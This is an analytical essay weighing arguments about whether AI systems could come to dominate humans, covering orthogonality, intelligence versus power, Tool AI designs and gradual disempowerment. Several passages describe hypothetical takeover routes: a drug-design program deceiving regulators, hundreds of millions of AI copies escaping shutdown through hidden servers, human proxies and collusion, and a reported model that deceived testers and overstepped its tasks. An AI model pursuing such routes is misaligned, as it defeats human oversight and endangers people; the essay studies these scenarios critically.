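David Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), argues that the mathematical results cited by supporters of the thesis do not show that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a related complaint about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The essay accepts that a very intelligent machine could in theory be indifferent to people, but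 objects that writers slide from this possibility to treating hostile AI as likely. These are reasonable criticisms of a forecast, but a person deciding whether to build such a machine might still want better evidence than the absence of a proof that it would seek power.

Even if machines seek power and have conflicting goals, disaster may not follow. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues that agents like this, in nature and among human groups, have often settled into arrangements short of catastrophe. Mountain gorillas live under such an arrangement, but humans set its terms. The argument is therefore a reason to think that extinction is less likely, but not that subordination is.

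### Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Another objection is that intelligent machines might escape control but could not keep just any goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard case for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

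In the premise about control, "intelligence" means general intelligence like ours, only more of it. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier looks for ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

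Müller and Cannon then try to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. A Go program has superhuman instrumental intelligence, but it reasons only about the game, so it threatens nobody. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would play better with more computing power and electricity, and if nobody could switch it off. To realise this, it has to consider the wider situation outside the game, as the general does. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do that could not also consider whether winning is worth the consequences.

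Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who fear such a machine expect it to think that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They do not expect it to think that a promise is worth keeping or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon consider this line between possible and impossible thoughts arbitrary.

Häggström replies that the argument needs no such line. A superintelligent machine could think about every item on the list, but it would judge each one by the goal it already had. If a machine that wants to maximise paperclips considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would usually be its current one. Häggström gives an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and all its paperclips unless it switches goals,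 and offers it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine would then switch because that would lead to more paperclips.

He adds that intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs, so a more intelligent machine would be less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that measures utility only by games of Go won, the statement that killing everyone has negative utility is false, other things being equal, so the machine can fully understand the statement and still reject it.

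One machine can have a general's breadth of view and use it entirely for a fixed purpose, which answers the charge that the argument must use two senses of intelligence. But this answer assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal. Müller and Cannon point out that humans reflect on their goals and change them, which Häggström attributes partly to our confusion about what we want. A machine that learned from human writing might be equally confused about what it wants, and reflection might then change its goals.

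It might not change them for the better. Müller and Cannon themselves mention, without endorsing it, that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction was the best outcome. Davis is more hopeful. He argues that a master manipulator would have to understand human morality, and he doubts that it would then be hard to get it to follow that morality. In its reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares this to understanding a stranger's motives, which does not make us share them. The comparison shows that understanding morality is not enough to make a system follow it, though that understanding may still make training easier.

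Step 5 holds whether or not the charge is correct. Müller and Cannon accept that an AI with superior general intelligence would be out of human control, and a machine that escaped control and then became ethical would still be in a position to dominate. Their discussion even gives step 6 some support, because a program with ten thousand skills, each confined to its own task, would have nothing to coordinate them.

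### Whether power depends on intelligence or on tools

A machine may have a reason to seek power but no way of getting it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters in assessing the effects of AI, and that talk of intelligence obscures it. People have greatly increased their power with tools while their brains have changed little. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, comparable to electricity or the internet.

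Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes predictions that control will remain mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. The predictions also include slow adoption of AI in areas where mistakes are dangerous, decades behind what is technically possible, because institutions and regulations limit the pace. If these predictions are right, machines would not soon get the resources they needed to dominate anyone.

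Capability is different from power, but a tool adds to the power of whoever directs it. A crane makes its operator stronger because it lifts only what the operator directs it to lift. An AI agent that manages a company's payments can move the same money whether or not it is following the company's instructions. Whether AI adds to human power therefore depends on whether people stay in control of it, and the history of cranes and electricity can't show whether they will.

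*AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* sets out a view opposed to Narayanan and Kapoor's, in which an agent better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination gains the leverage to take over resources and institutions. This view identifies the abilities that matter, as Brock asked, but leaves out most of the steps between having them and taking over. For example, a persuasive machine might win customers, then use the income to rent computers and hire people who don't know who they are working for. Banks, employees or the police could notice at each step.

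Davis had earlier objected to what he saw as Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity had made humans spectacularly powerful. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to relate to us as we relate to mice, and Davis asked what would follow if it related to us more as an elephant does to a mouse.

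MIRI replies that machines are likely to differ from people far more than elephants differ from mice. A group of artificial scientists no better than human ones, but a million times faster, could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Davis had argued that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine can eventually do the same things, but saving time can decide a contest.

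The figures apply only to thinking. MIRI acknowledges that if a discovery depends on building a huge particle accelerator, the resources for building it may matter more than the speed of thought. If a share *s* of a project's time goes on work that faster thinking can't shorten, and thinking becomes *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

Suppose a ten-year project includes two years of construction. Then *s* is 0.2, and a millionfold gain in thinking speed makes the project only about five times faster. If construction takes 1 percent of the time, the project becomes about 100 times faster. A fast machine without resources would therefore have its greatest advantage in work that needs little equipment, such as mathematics or finding flaws in software.

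MIRI also suggests using "intelligence" for the kind of power that does not depend on an agent's physical strength or the particular features of its environment. This makes the link between intelligence and power true almost by definition. It also weakens step 4, because high scores on unfamiliar games are evidence that a machine learns well but don't show that it has this kind of power.

Davis proposed denying machines freedom and resources directly. Conventional, well-understood programs would run the power grid and nuclear weapons. Every robot that might try to preserve itself would contain a device, out of its reach, that cut its power on a signal or even set off a small grenade. These precautions are sensible for a robot but would do less against software that had copied itself to computers in several countries, because no single switch would stop it.

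### Whether the cleverest people have the most power

LeCun and Zador write that, even among humans, those who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest. Sweden has unusually good evidence on this because its army used to test nearly every young man. In *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched the test results of 1.3 million men with their later careers. Of these men, 26,000 went on to run a company. The army measured cognitive ability with written tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed the men to judge qualities such as social maturity, persistence and emotional stability, which economists call noncognitive ability.

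In a study of 1.3 million men by Adams and colleagues, the median chief executive of a large company (one with at least $1.3 billion in assets) was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability. About 220,000 of the men must have scored at least as well. Noncognitive ability better predicted who became a chief executive. When the study combined both abilities with height, weighting each by its effect on appointments, the median large-company chief was in the top 5 percent. For every large-company chief, more than 100 male managers had a better combination than that median but did not get such a job during the seven years of the study.

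Cognitive ability still helped. Seventeen percent of these chief executives came from the top 4 percent of men in cognitive ability. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the smartest people may not want the pressure and uncertainty of the job, which could explain why the share was not higher. This fits LeCun's view that intelligence and ambition are separate.

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same army tests to study Swedish politicians. On the cognitive scale of 1 to 9, male mayors scored on average 1.3 points (0.68 standard deviations) above the male population, and members of parliament 1.6 points (0.84 standard deviations) above it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of parliament did better than about 80 percent of men.

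| Group | How its cognitive scores compare |
|---|---|
| Elected local politicians | Similar to heads of firms with 10–25 employees |
| Mayors | The same as heads of firms with 25–250 employees |
| Members of parliament | Between heads of firms with 25–250 employees and heads of larger ones |
| Lawyers and academic social scientists | Above chief executives and mayors |
| Doctors | Highest of the groups compared |

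Academic economists and political scientists had among the lowest leadership scores, which came from an interview with a psychologist. Politicians' lead over their own brothers on the cognitive test was 70 percent as large as their lead over the population, so family background does not explain most of their advantage. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that Swedish politics selects for ability. Their data support LeCun in one respect, since the people in the cleverest professions do not govern. But politicians are distinctly cleverer than average, and more so at higher levels of office.

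The differences between people may be too small to test what a much more intelligent machine could do. Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, noted that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis agreed. Suppose a person's power is the sum of intelligence, with a standard deviation of 1, and other factors such as money, friends and luck, which together have a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between intelligence and power is then only about 0.32. Yet someone 10 units above average in intelligence, and average in the other factors, would have more power than about 99.9 percent of people.

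The example shows that much greater intelligence could add a lot of power even if the correlation between intelligence and power among people is weak. It does not show that this happens, because it assumes that each extra unit of intelligence adds as much power as the last. It also assumes that the newcomer has an average share of everything else, whereas a machine starts without citizenship, property or old friends. Even in the example, roughly six million of the world's eight billion people would have more power than the newcomer.

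The Swedish studies also describe who rises under rules that nearly everyone accepts. A mayor can direct a cleverer doctor because voters, courts and employees recognise the mayor's authority. The same rules could protect people from a more intelligent machine as long as the machine had to respect them. The studies can't show whether intelligence would matter more in a contest over the rules themselves.

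### Designs that keep intelligence and power apart

If power needs more than intelligence, developers could try to supply the intelligence without the rest. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Aguirre (2025), defines AGI as a system that combines three properties to a high degree: it acts independently (autonomy), handles a wide range of tasks and adapts to new ones (generality), and does cognitive work well (intelligence). A system can have some of these properties without the others. A chess program is highly competent but narrow, and a driverless car is autonomous but does only one job. A model that answers questions on any subject may be competent and general but do nothing until a person prompts it.

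Aguirre wants governments to prevent the combination and encourage "Tool AI", which lacks a high level of at least one of the three properties. Developers of systems that combine all three would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Makers of safer systems would get legal protection. He also proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, which would limit a machine's resources as well as its abilities. Because Aguirre's generality covers both wide scope and the ability to adapt, his scheme does not settle whether a broad but unadaptable machine would be safe, which is the question in step 6.

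Developers can withhold autonomy only if a system stays within the limits they set, and greater capability does not ensure that it will. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. One model can't establish a trend, and a model that oversteps its task is not necessarily seeking power. OpenAI found the problem through testing, and people still had the authority to stop the release.

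*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) goes further and proposes a machine with no goals of its own, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could also serve as a safeguard on other AI systems. If it estimated that an agent's planned action had a 3 percent chance of seriously harming someone, and the limit was 1 percent, separate software would block the action.

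Such a machine could have superior general intelligence without pursuing anything, like the machine in the locked room. But someone could ask it which action would probably earn the most money, have a simple program carry out that action, report the result to the machine and ask again. The machine, the program and the user's aim would together form an agent. In the debate with LeCun and Russell, Bengio had already asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed, even if safe designs existed.

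## Whether machines could dominate without superior general intelligence

According to step 6 of the argument, breadth of function without superior general intelligence would not put machines in a position to dominate humans. People who doubt this have described several ways it could be false. A machine might be overwhelmingly good at a few decisive skills and mediocre at everything else. Machines might be no more intelligent than people but greatly outnumber them. Or ordinary AI systems might take over so much work that people gradually lose their influence, even though no machine is trying to take it.

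### A few decisive skills

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) writes in *Human ≠ AGI* that an AI can be dangerous without being general, as long as it is "superior to humans in a few strategic domains". He says little to defend this claim, and his definition of generality is unusually strict. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so humans are not general either. His claim therefore covers both a machine that learns as well as a person does and one that can hardly learn at all. The second is the better test of step 6, and most of the debate about decisive skills concerns machines like it.

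Yampolskiy also thinks that an agent combining the AI programs of 2020, which could translate hundreds of languages and win most games, would have outperformed any single person on average across all possible problems. Yet such an agent would hardly have threatened human control, because a high average does little to help an agent gain power if most of those problems have nothing to do with power.

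In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six skills that would matter more. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises them.

| Skill | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control and winning support |
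| Hacking | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on taking control |

Bostrom calls these skills "superpowers" only when an agent's ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks readers easily miss this condition. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he uses "supercapability" for an ability that is merely enormous by present standards. A program that could find a thousand security holes in an hour would have a supercapability. If computer owners ran the same program first and repaired the holes, an attacker would gain little from it.

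One skill can also produce others. An AI that was good only at AI research might give itself social skills, and eventually every other skill on the list. By the time it dominated anyone, it would probably have superior general intelligence, so it would not be a counterexample to step 6. But people watching only for general intelligence would have overlooked the AI while it was still easy to stop.

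In his 2014 post *An example of deadly nongeneral AI*, based partly on an idea of Ord's, Stuart Armstrong described a program that stays narrow. It designs medicines, and its goal is to minimize the number of people who die in the year that starts 49 years from now. Fewer people will die that year if fewer are alive, so the program tries to shrink the population before then. Its knowledge covers only biology and epidemiology. Regulators will approve a drug if patients improve and none die during a few years of trials, so the program designs one that passes the trials and causes sterility or death later. Armstrong supposes that it would also find a way for the harm to reach people who never took the drug.

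One reader of the post objected that a program with no understanding of people would have no reason to hide its plan, so an operator could ask what each drug was supposed to do. The reply was that the program might print only the design and its estimated benefits, and nobody would realise that "reduced mortality" meant everyone was already dead. Another reader doubted that a narrow program could understand death, but a program that designs drugs might only need to know whether the heart has stopped.

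A third objection, which is harder to answer, is that the program has to consider population size, which has little to do with medicine. Its developers would more naturally have asked it to lower the risk of death for people already alive, and with that goal it would have no reason to kill anyone. The story is therefore a weak forecast, but it shows that a machine could carry out a disastrous plan without understanding the people it harmed.

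### Catastrophe without dominance

If Armstrong's drug killed everyone, human dominance would end, but the program would not have become dominant, because it would still only be designing medicines.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from a major one. A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term, is enough to achieve complete world domination. A major strategic advantage is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which Sotala takes to mean ten million or more deaths. An AI whose attack destroyed both humanity and itself would have had a major advantage but would never have dominated the world.

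Sotala thinks that discussions of superintelligence neglect "crucial capabilities", such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala writes that these could appear anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. How skilled an AI would have to be depends on the defences it faced, since the same skill in biological warfare is less dangerous to a world with better biological defences. A machine might not even need unusual skill. Sotala notes that anyone who controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

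*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, from the newsletter Transformer, argues that a malicious expert could make a new bioweapon with a model that was good only at biology. It predicts that, because AI progress is uneven, the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. But it also says that loss of control, unlike these harms, does depend on AGI. It doesn't explain this difference, though a fairly good reason is that an attacker may need to succeed only once to kill a great many people, while a ruler has to keep succeeding because people who are still alive will respond.

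In the comments below the reading group's guide, one person worried about a program that could only trade shares but did it so well that it made trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close the electronic markets rather than accept this, and that anyone who wanted shares would then have to buy them in person and sign on paper. The program would still own a great deal, but a court could freeze its accounts, and its knowledge of share prices would not help it work out what to do next.

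A comment on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that a narrow machine has only one way of taking over, while a general one can search for the easiest. If each method had a 10 percent chance of success, a machine that could try ten independent methods would succeed about 65 percent of the time, provided that a failed attempt did not expose it.

Armstrong nevertheless suggests in the same essay that the most dangerous AI might be a specialist. He imagines three machines that are equally hard to build, and measures each one's power by multiplying its scores, from 0 to 100, for social, spatial and scientific ability.

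| Machine | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist wins only because Armstrong assumed that a machine scoring 20 in all three abilities would be harder to build. Such a machine would have a power of 8,000. Because the model multiplies the scores, a machine that scores 0 in any ability has no power, however good it is at the other two. So even in this model, which Armstrong designed to favour specialists, a machine needs a little generality.

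Another commenter points out that a human partner can supply what a narrow program lacks. In Armstrong's model, a person who scores 5 in everything has a power of 125, which rises to 2,500 with a tool that lifts one score to 100. Such a partnership seems the most likely way for a narrow program to contribute to lasting domination, but the person would then be the dominant party.

A narrow machine might keep some power of its own if it controlled something that people could not replace. Suppose a government put a simple program in charge of its nuclear missiles and set it to launch them if anyone tampered with it. People might have to leave it running for decades, even though it never learned anything. The threat would be terrible, but it would only stop people from interfering with the missiles. They would still decide where to live, what to build and whom to elect. People have much broader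 power over gorillas, since they decide nearly everything about where gorillas can live.

Bostrom argues that strength in a few narrow areas could be enough for an agent to take over much of the accessible universe, but he is discussing an agent that is patient, careful about threats to its existence, and without opponents. A machine trying to dominate humans would have billions of opponents, who would change their behaviour whenever they discovered what it was doing. To stay ahead of them, it would need to solve problems its developers had not prepared it for, which requires some general intelligence, though not necessarily more than people have.

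### Machines that outnumber people

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. He imagines a system that can do more or less anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He asks only whether such systems would win if they turned against humans, not why they might do so.

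The argument depends on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky takes his method from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. He assumes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that one copy then needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the number of copies that the same amount of computation could run for a year is

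$$N = \frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{8}$$

That is 320 million copies, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could run for all 8,760 hours in a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so they would work as many hours as 1.4 billion employees. They could also earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

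The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, there would be 32 million copies instead of 320 million. Karnofsky chose figures that suit an early arrival of such AI, in about 2036, and says that Cotra's central estimates would give a larger population.

Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop the machines by switching off computers, because the machines might recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or appear to be working for a company while using its servers for their own purposes. They would need only a modest number of computers that nobody could shut down. Keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger, since an escaped copy could multiply on the world's many other computers.

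He also doesn't think it would help much if many companies and governments had their own AI, because their systems might all side with one another against humans. Drexler disagrees. He writes that deceptive collusion among AI systems would require "peculiar and fragile preconditions", and that people could use advanced AI to strengthen their defences before dangerous agents appeared.

Suppose each of the 320 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of reporting a plot. If they decided independently, about 320 would report it, and the plot would fail. But copies of one model are much more alike than soldiers in an army. Given the same information, they would tend to make the same choice, so nearly all of them might report the plot or none might. Karnofsky's argument is therefore more convincing if the world runs on copies of one model than if it uses many unrelated systems to check one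 another.

If he is right, machines could dominate humans even if no single machine had superior general intelligence. A defender of step 6 could reply that the copies are superior as a group. This is reasonable, because Bostrom counts a large group of ordinary minds as one possible form of superintelligence, and human dominance also seems to depend on large numbers of people sharing what they learn. But step 6 is then much less reassuring, because people could lose control even if they made sure that no machine was cleverer than a person.

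However, having many copies doesn't help a machine that cannot learn. A group of 320 million calculators could only do arithmetic, whereas Karnofsky's copies can do research, make plans and deceive people.

### Conquerors without superior intelligence

Small groups of people have sometimes conquered far larger ones that were just as intelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo discusses three such cases in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

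Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. The city rebelled in 1520 and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. They returned in 1521 and took the city with an army of about 1,000 Spaniards, roughly 1 percent of the total, and at least 80,000 warriors from peoples who resented Aztec rule.

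Francisco Pizarro arrived in the large Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised to meet its emperor in peace, then captured him at the meeting. By 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers, although some of his enemies had more cannons.

Better weapons helped all three men, but Kokotajlo doubts that they were enough. He thinks 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and expert training in using it, would not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. The Portuguese had been capturing African ports for a century, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over with abilities only somewhat better than its opponents', perhaps by advising one group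 of humans in a conflict with another.

Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that disease was mostly responsible for the conquests. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killed their emperor and led to a civil war over the succession. By one estimate, it killed between 60 and 90 percent of the population within a few years. Barnett added that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first accepted that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but changed his mind after reading three long history books. Afonso's campaign supports his later view, because it involved neither plague nor civil war. But Afonso wanted only ports, so his success is weaker evidence of how a small force could take over a whole society.

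In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. An army of 500 that doubled with every victory would have 128,000 soldiers after eight victories. A conqueror who grows this way never has to be stronger than everyone else combined.

Holding on to a conquest was harder. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped, led a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Spaniards took about 40 years to control the region completely. In Mexico they ruled at first through local elites and existing tribute systems. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk says the last native rebellion there ended only in 1933.

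These cases are good evidence that one group can dominate another without being more intelligent, but not that it can do so without general intelligence. Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed and had to learn quickly which peoples resented the Aztecs and what those peoples would accept in return for their help. A machine with his weapons but no ability to learn would probably have attacked Tenochtitlán with only 500 men and lost.

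### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even if no machine tried to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people, because nothing gets made, written or governed without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much this dependence protects us, because we have never lived without it.

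Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of the country's income for more than a century. Coffee is available partly because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and customers can pay for it because they have jobs too. If AI systems did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. A company that disliked this could not easily refuse to adopt AI, since rivals with cheaper and faster AI would take its customers. People might also be discouraged from learning skills that machines could soon have, which would make the machines more necessary.

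AI could replace people as artists and even as companions, so people would have less influence over the ideas and stories that spread. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would need their citizens less and have less reason to represent them. AI could also give a government more influence over what citizens think and do, which would make it harder for them to organise against the government.

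Each change makes the others harder to reverse. For example, voters might want a law to protect jobs, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of that money to influence politicians and public opinion.

In the milder outcome, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose people account for 95 percent of spending and AI-run businesses for 5 percent. If human spending grows by 2 percent a year and the businesses' spending by 20 percent, people will spend 49 percent more after 20 years, but their share of the total will have fallen to 42 percent. In the more severe outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

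Superior intelligence isn't necessary for the first steps, because an employer also cares about price. Suppose a clerk earns $200 a day and handles 50 insurance claims, which comes to $4 a claim. A program that handled each claim for 10 cents, but whose mistakes cost an average of $2 per claim, would still save the employer almost half. Thousands of such programs, each made for one job, could replace many people even if none of the programs could learn a new task. This challenges step 6 more directly than a superhuman hacker or an army of copies does, because it relies on breadth.

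But Kulveit and colleagues think AI may outperform people in nearly all cognitive work, including deciding when to use a calculation. They expect this to set AI apart from earlier machines, which took over particular tasks, such as weaving and washing clothes, while people moved into other work. Their view comes close to assuming general intelligence. If machines could do only the jobs that developers had prepared them for, people would keep the unfamiliar jobs and the job of preparing the machines. The machines would depend on those people, even if there were few of them.

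The evidence from 2026 shows machines replacing people in individual tasks more clearly than in whole roles. In physics, the best AI models could solve day-long problems cheaply but still failed most of their attempts at whole research projects. Translators may be more exposed than physicists because much of their work consists of similar tasks. Transformer writes that AI has already upended the translation job market. None of this yet shows that people are losing influence over governments or culture, which is the more serious part of the prediction.

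*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both this account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This could be a weakness, because AI development depends on chip factories, electricity and investment. If AI damaged the economic and political systems that provide them, its progress might stall and people might regain some influence. The problem is smaller for the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the economy keeps growing while serving people less and less.

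### Whether people keep the decisions

Drexler also expects AI to become able to do almost every job, but he is much less worried that people will lose control as a result. He thinks developers will build many systems that each provide a service, such as translation, engineering design or medical research, and won't need a single agent that does everything.

Drexler gives the example of cancer research, which he argues nobody would treat as one task for one machine. Some systems would model cells and others would run experiments or compare proposals, while doctors, patients and regulators would keep the roles they already have by law. He is answering other writers, who have warned that a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments.

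Drexler's set of services has general intelligence as well as breadth, because it includes the service of developing new services, which he treats as equivalent to general intelligence. The ability to learn belongs to the set as a whole. If he is right, superhuman general intelligence could exist without any machine that dominates people. This challenges step 5, the claim that more intelligent machines would be in a position to dominate, more than it challenges step 6.

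In *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later update, Drexler writes that his model fits the era of large language models quite well, although the technology is nothing like what he expected. The fit now looks less close, because a single model can supply many of the services he imagined as separate.

Drexler disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about who would make the decisions. Drexler accepts that people will hand over choices that machines must make quickly, such as how to guide a missile or when to trade a share. He doesn't expect them to hand over strategic choices, which allow more time. He argues that a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a person can choose among them without losing much. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to those that don't. They also think AI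 systems will do too much, too fast, for people to follow.

Both could be right about the same organisation. A bank's directors might choose its lending policy once a year from three good proposals, while an AI system writes the proposals and decides ten million loan applications. The directors would have kept the strategic decision, but the decisions they had handed over would affect most customers' lives more.

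People can also keep formal authority but lose real control. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a company but has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it. Drexler's menu of options protects human control only if people sometimes reject every option and can bear the consequences.

Drexler predicts that "senior human decision makers" will keep their authority, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with humanity as a whole. A president and a few executives might direct all the machines and no longer need anyone else's work, taxes or support. Humans would still dominate machines, but most people would have no more say than in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues fear.

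### Breadth and general intelligence together

Breadth of function and superior general intelligence can occur separately or together, which gives four combinations.

| | Without superior general intelligence | With superior general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Few functions | A calculator; a superhuman hacking program | A fast learner with few skills so far |
| Many functions | A full set of AI services that cannot develop new ones | A superintelligence |

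A calculator adds a little to human dominance rather than threatening it, because people can use it to build better tools. A superhuman hacking program could shut down power grids and hospitals, and might help one government control another. But it could not govern anyone by itself, because people could disconnect their computers or go back to paper.

A full set of AI services could do far more to change who has power, since it might leave most people without paid work and make its owners extremely powerful. But if the services could not develop new ones, their owners would still need human experts whenever something unexpected happened. Drexler's version can develop new services, and it counts as superior general intelligence if it does so better than people can.

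The fast learner would be harmless at first but might not stay that way for long. Suppose it needed a day to master each skill and 1,000 skills to compete for control. One copy would take almost three years, which might give people time to notice and respond, but a thousand copies would take a day if each learned a different skill and shared it with the others.

A superintelligence would have the skills to dominate humans. With enough freedom and resources, it could also be in a position to do so, and whether it did would depend on its goals.

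Each of Karnofsky's 320 million copies has many functions but only human-level general intelligence, so on its own it belongs with the services in the table. Taken together, the copies may belong with the superintelligence.
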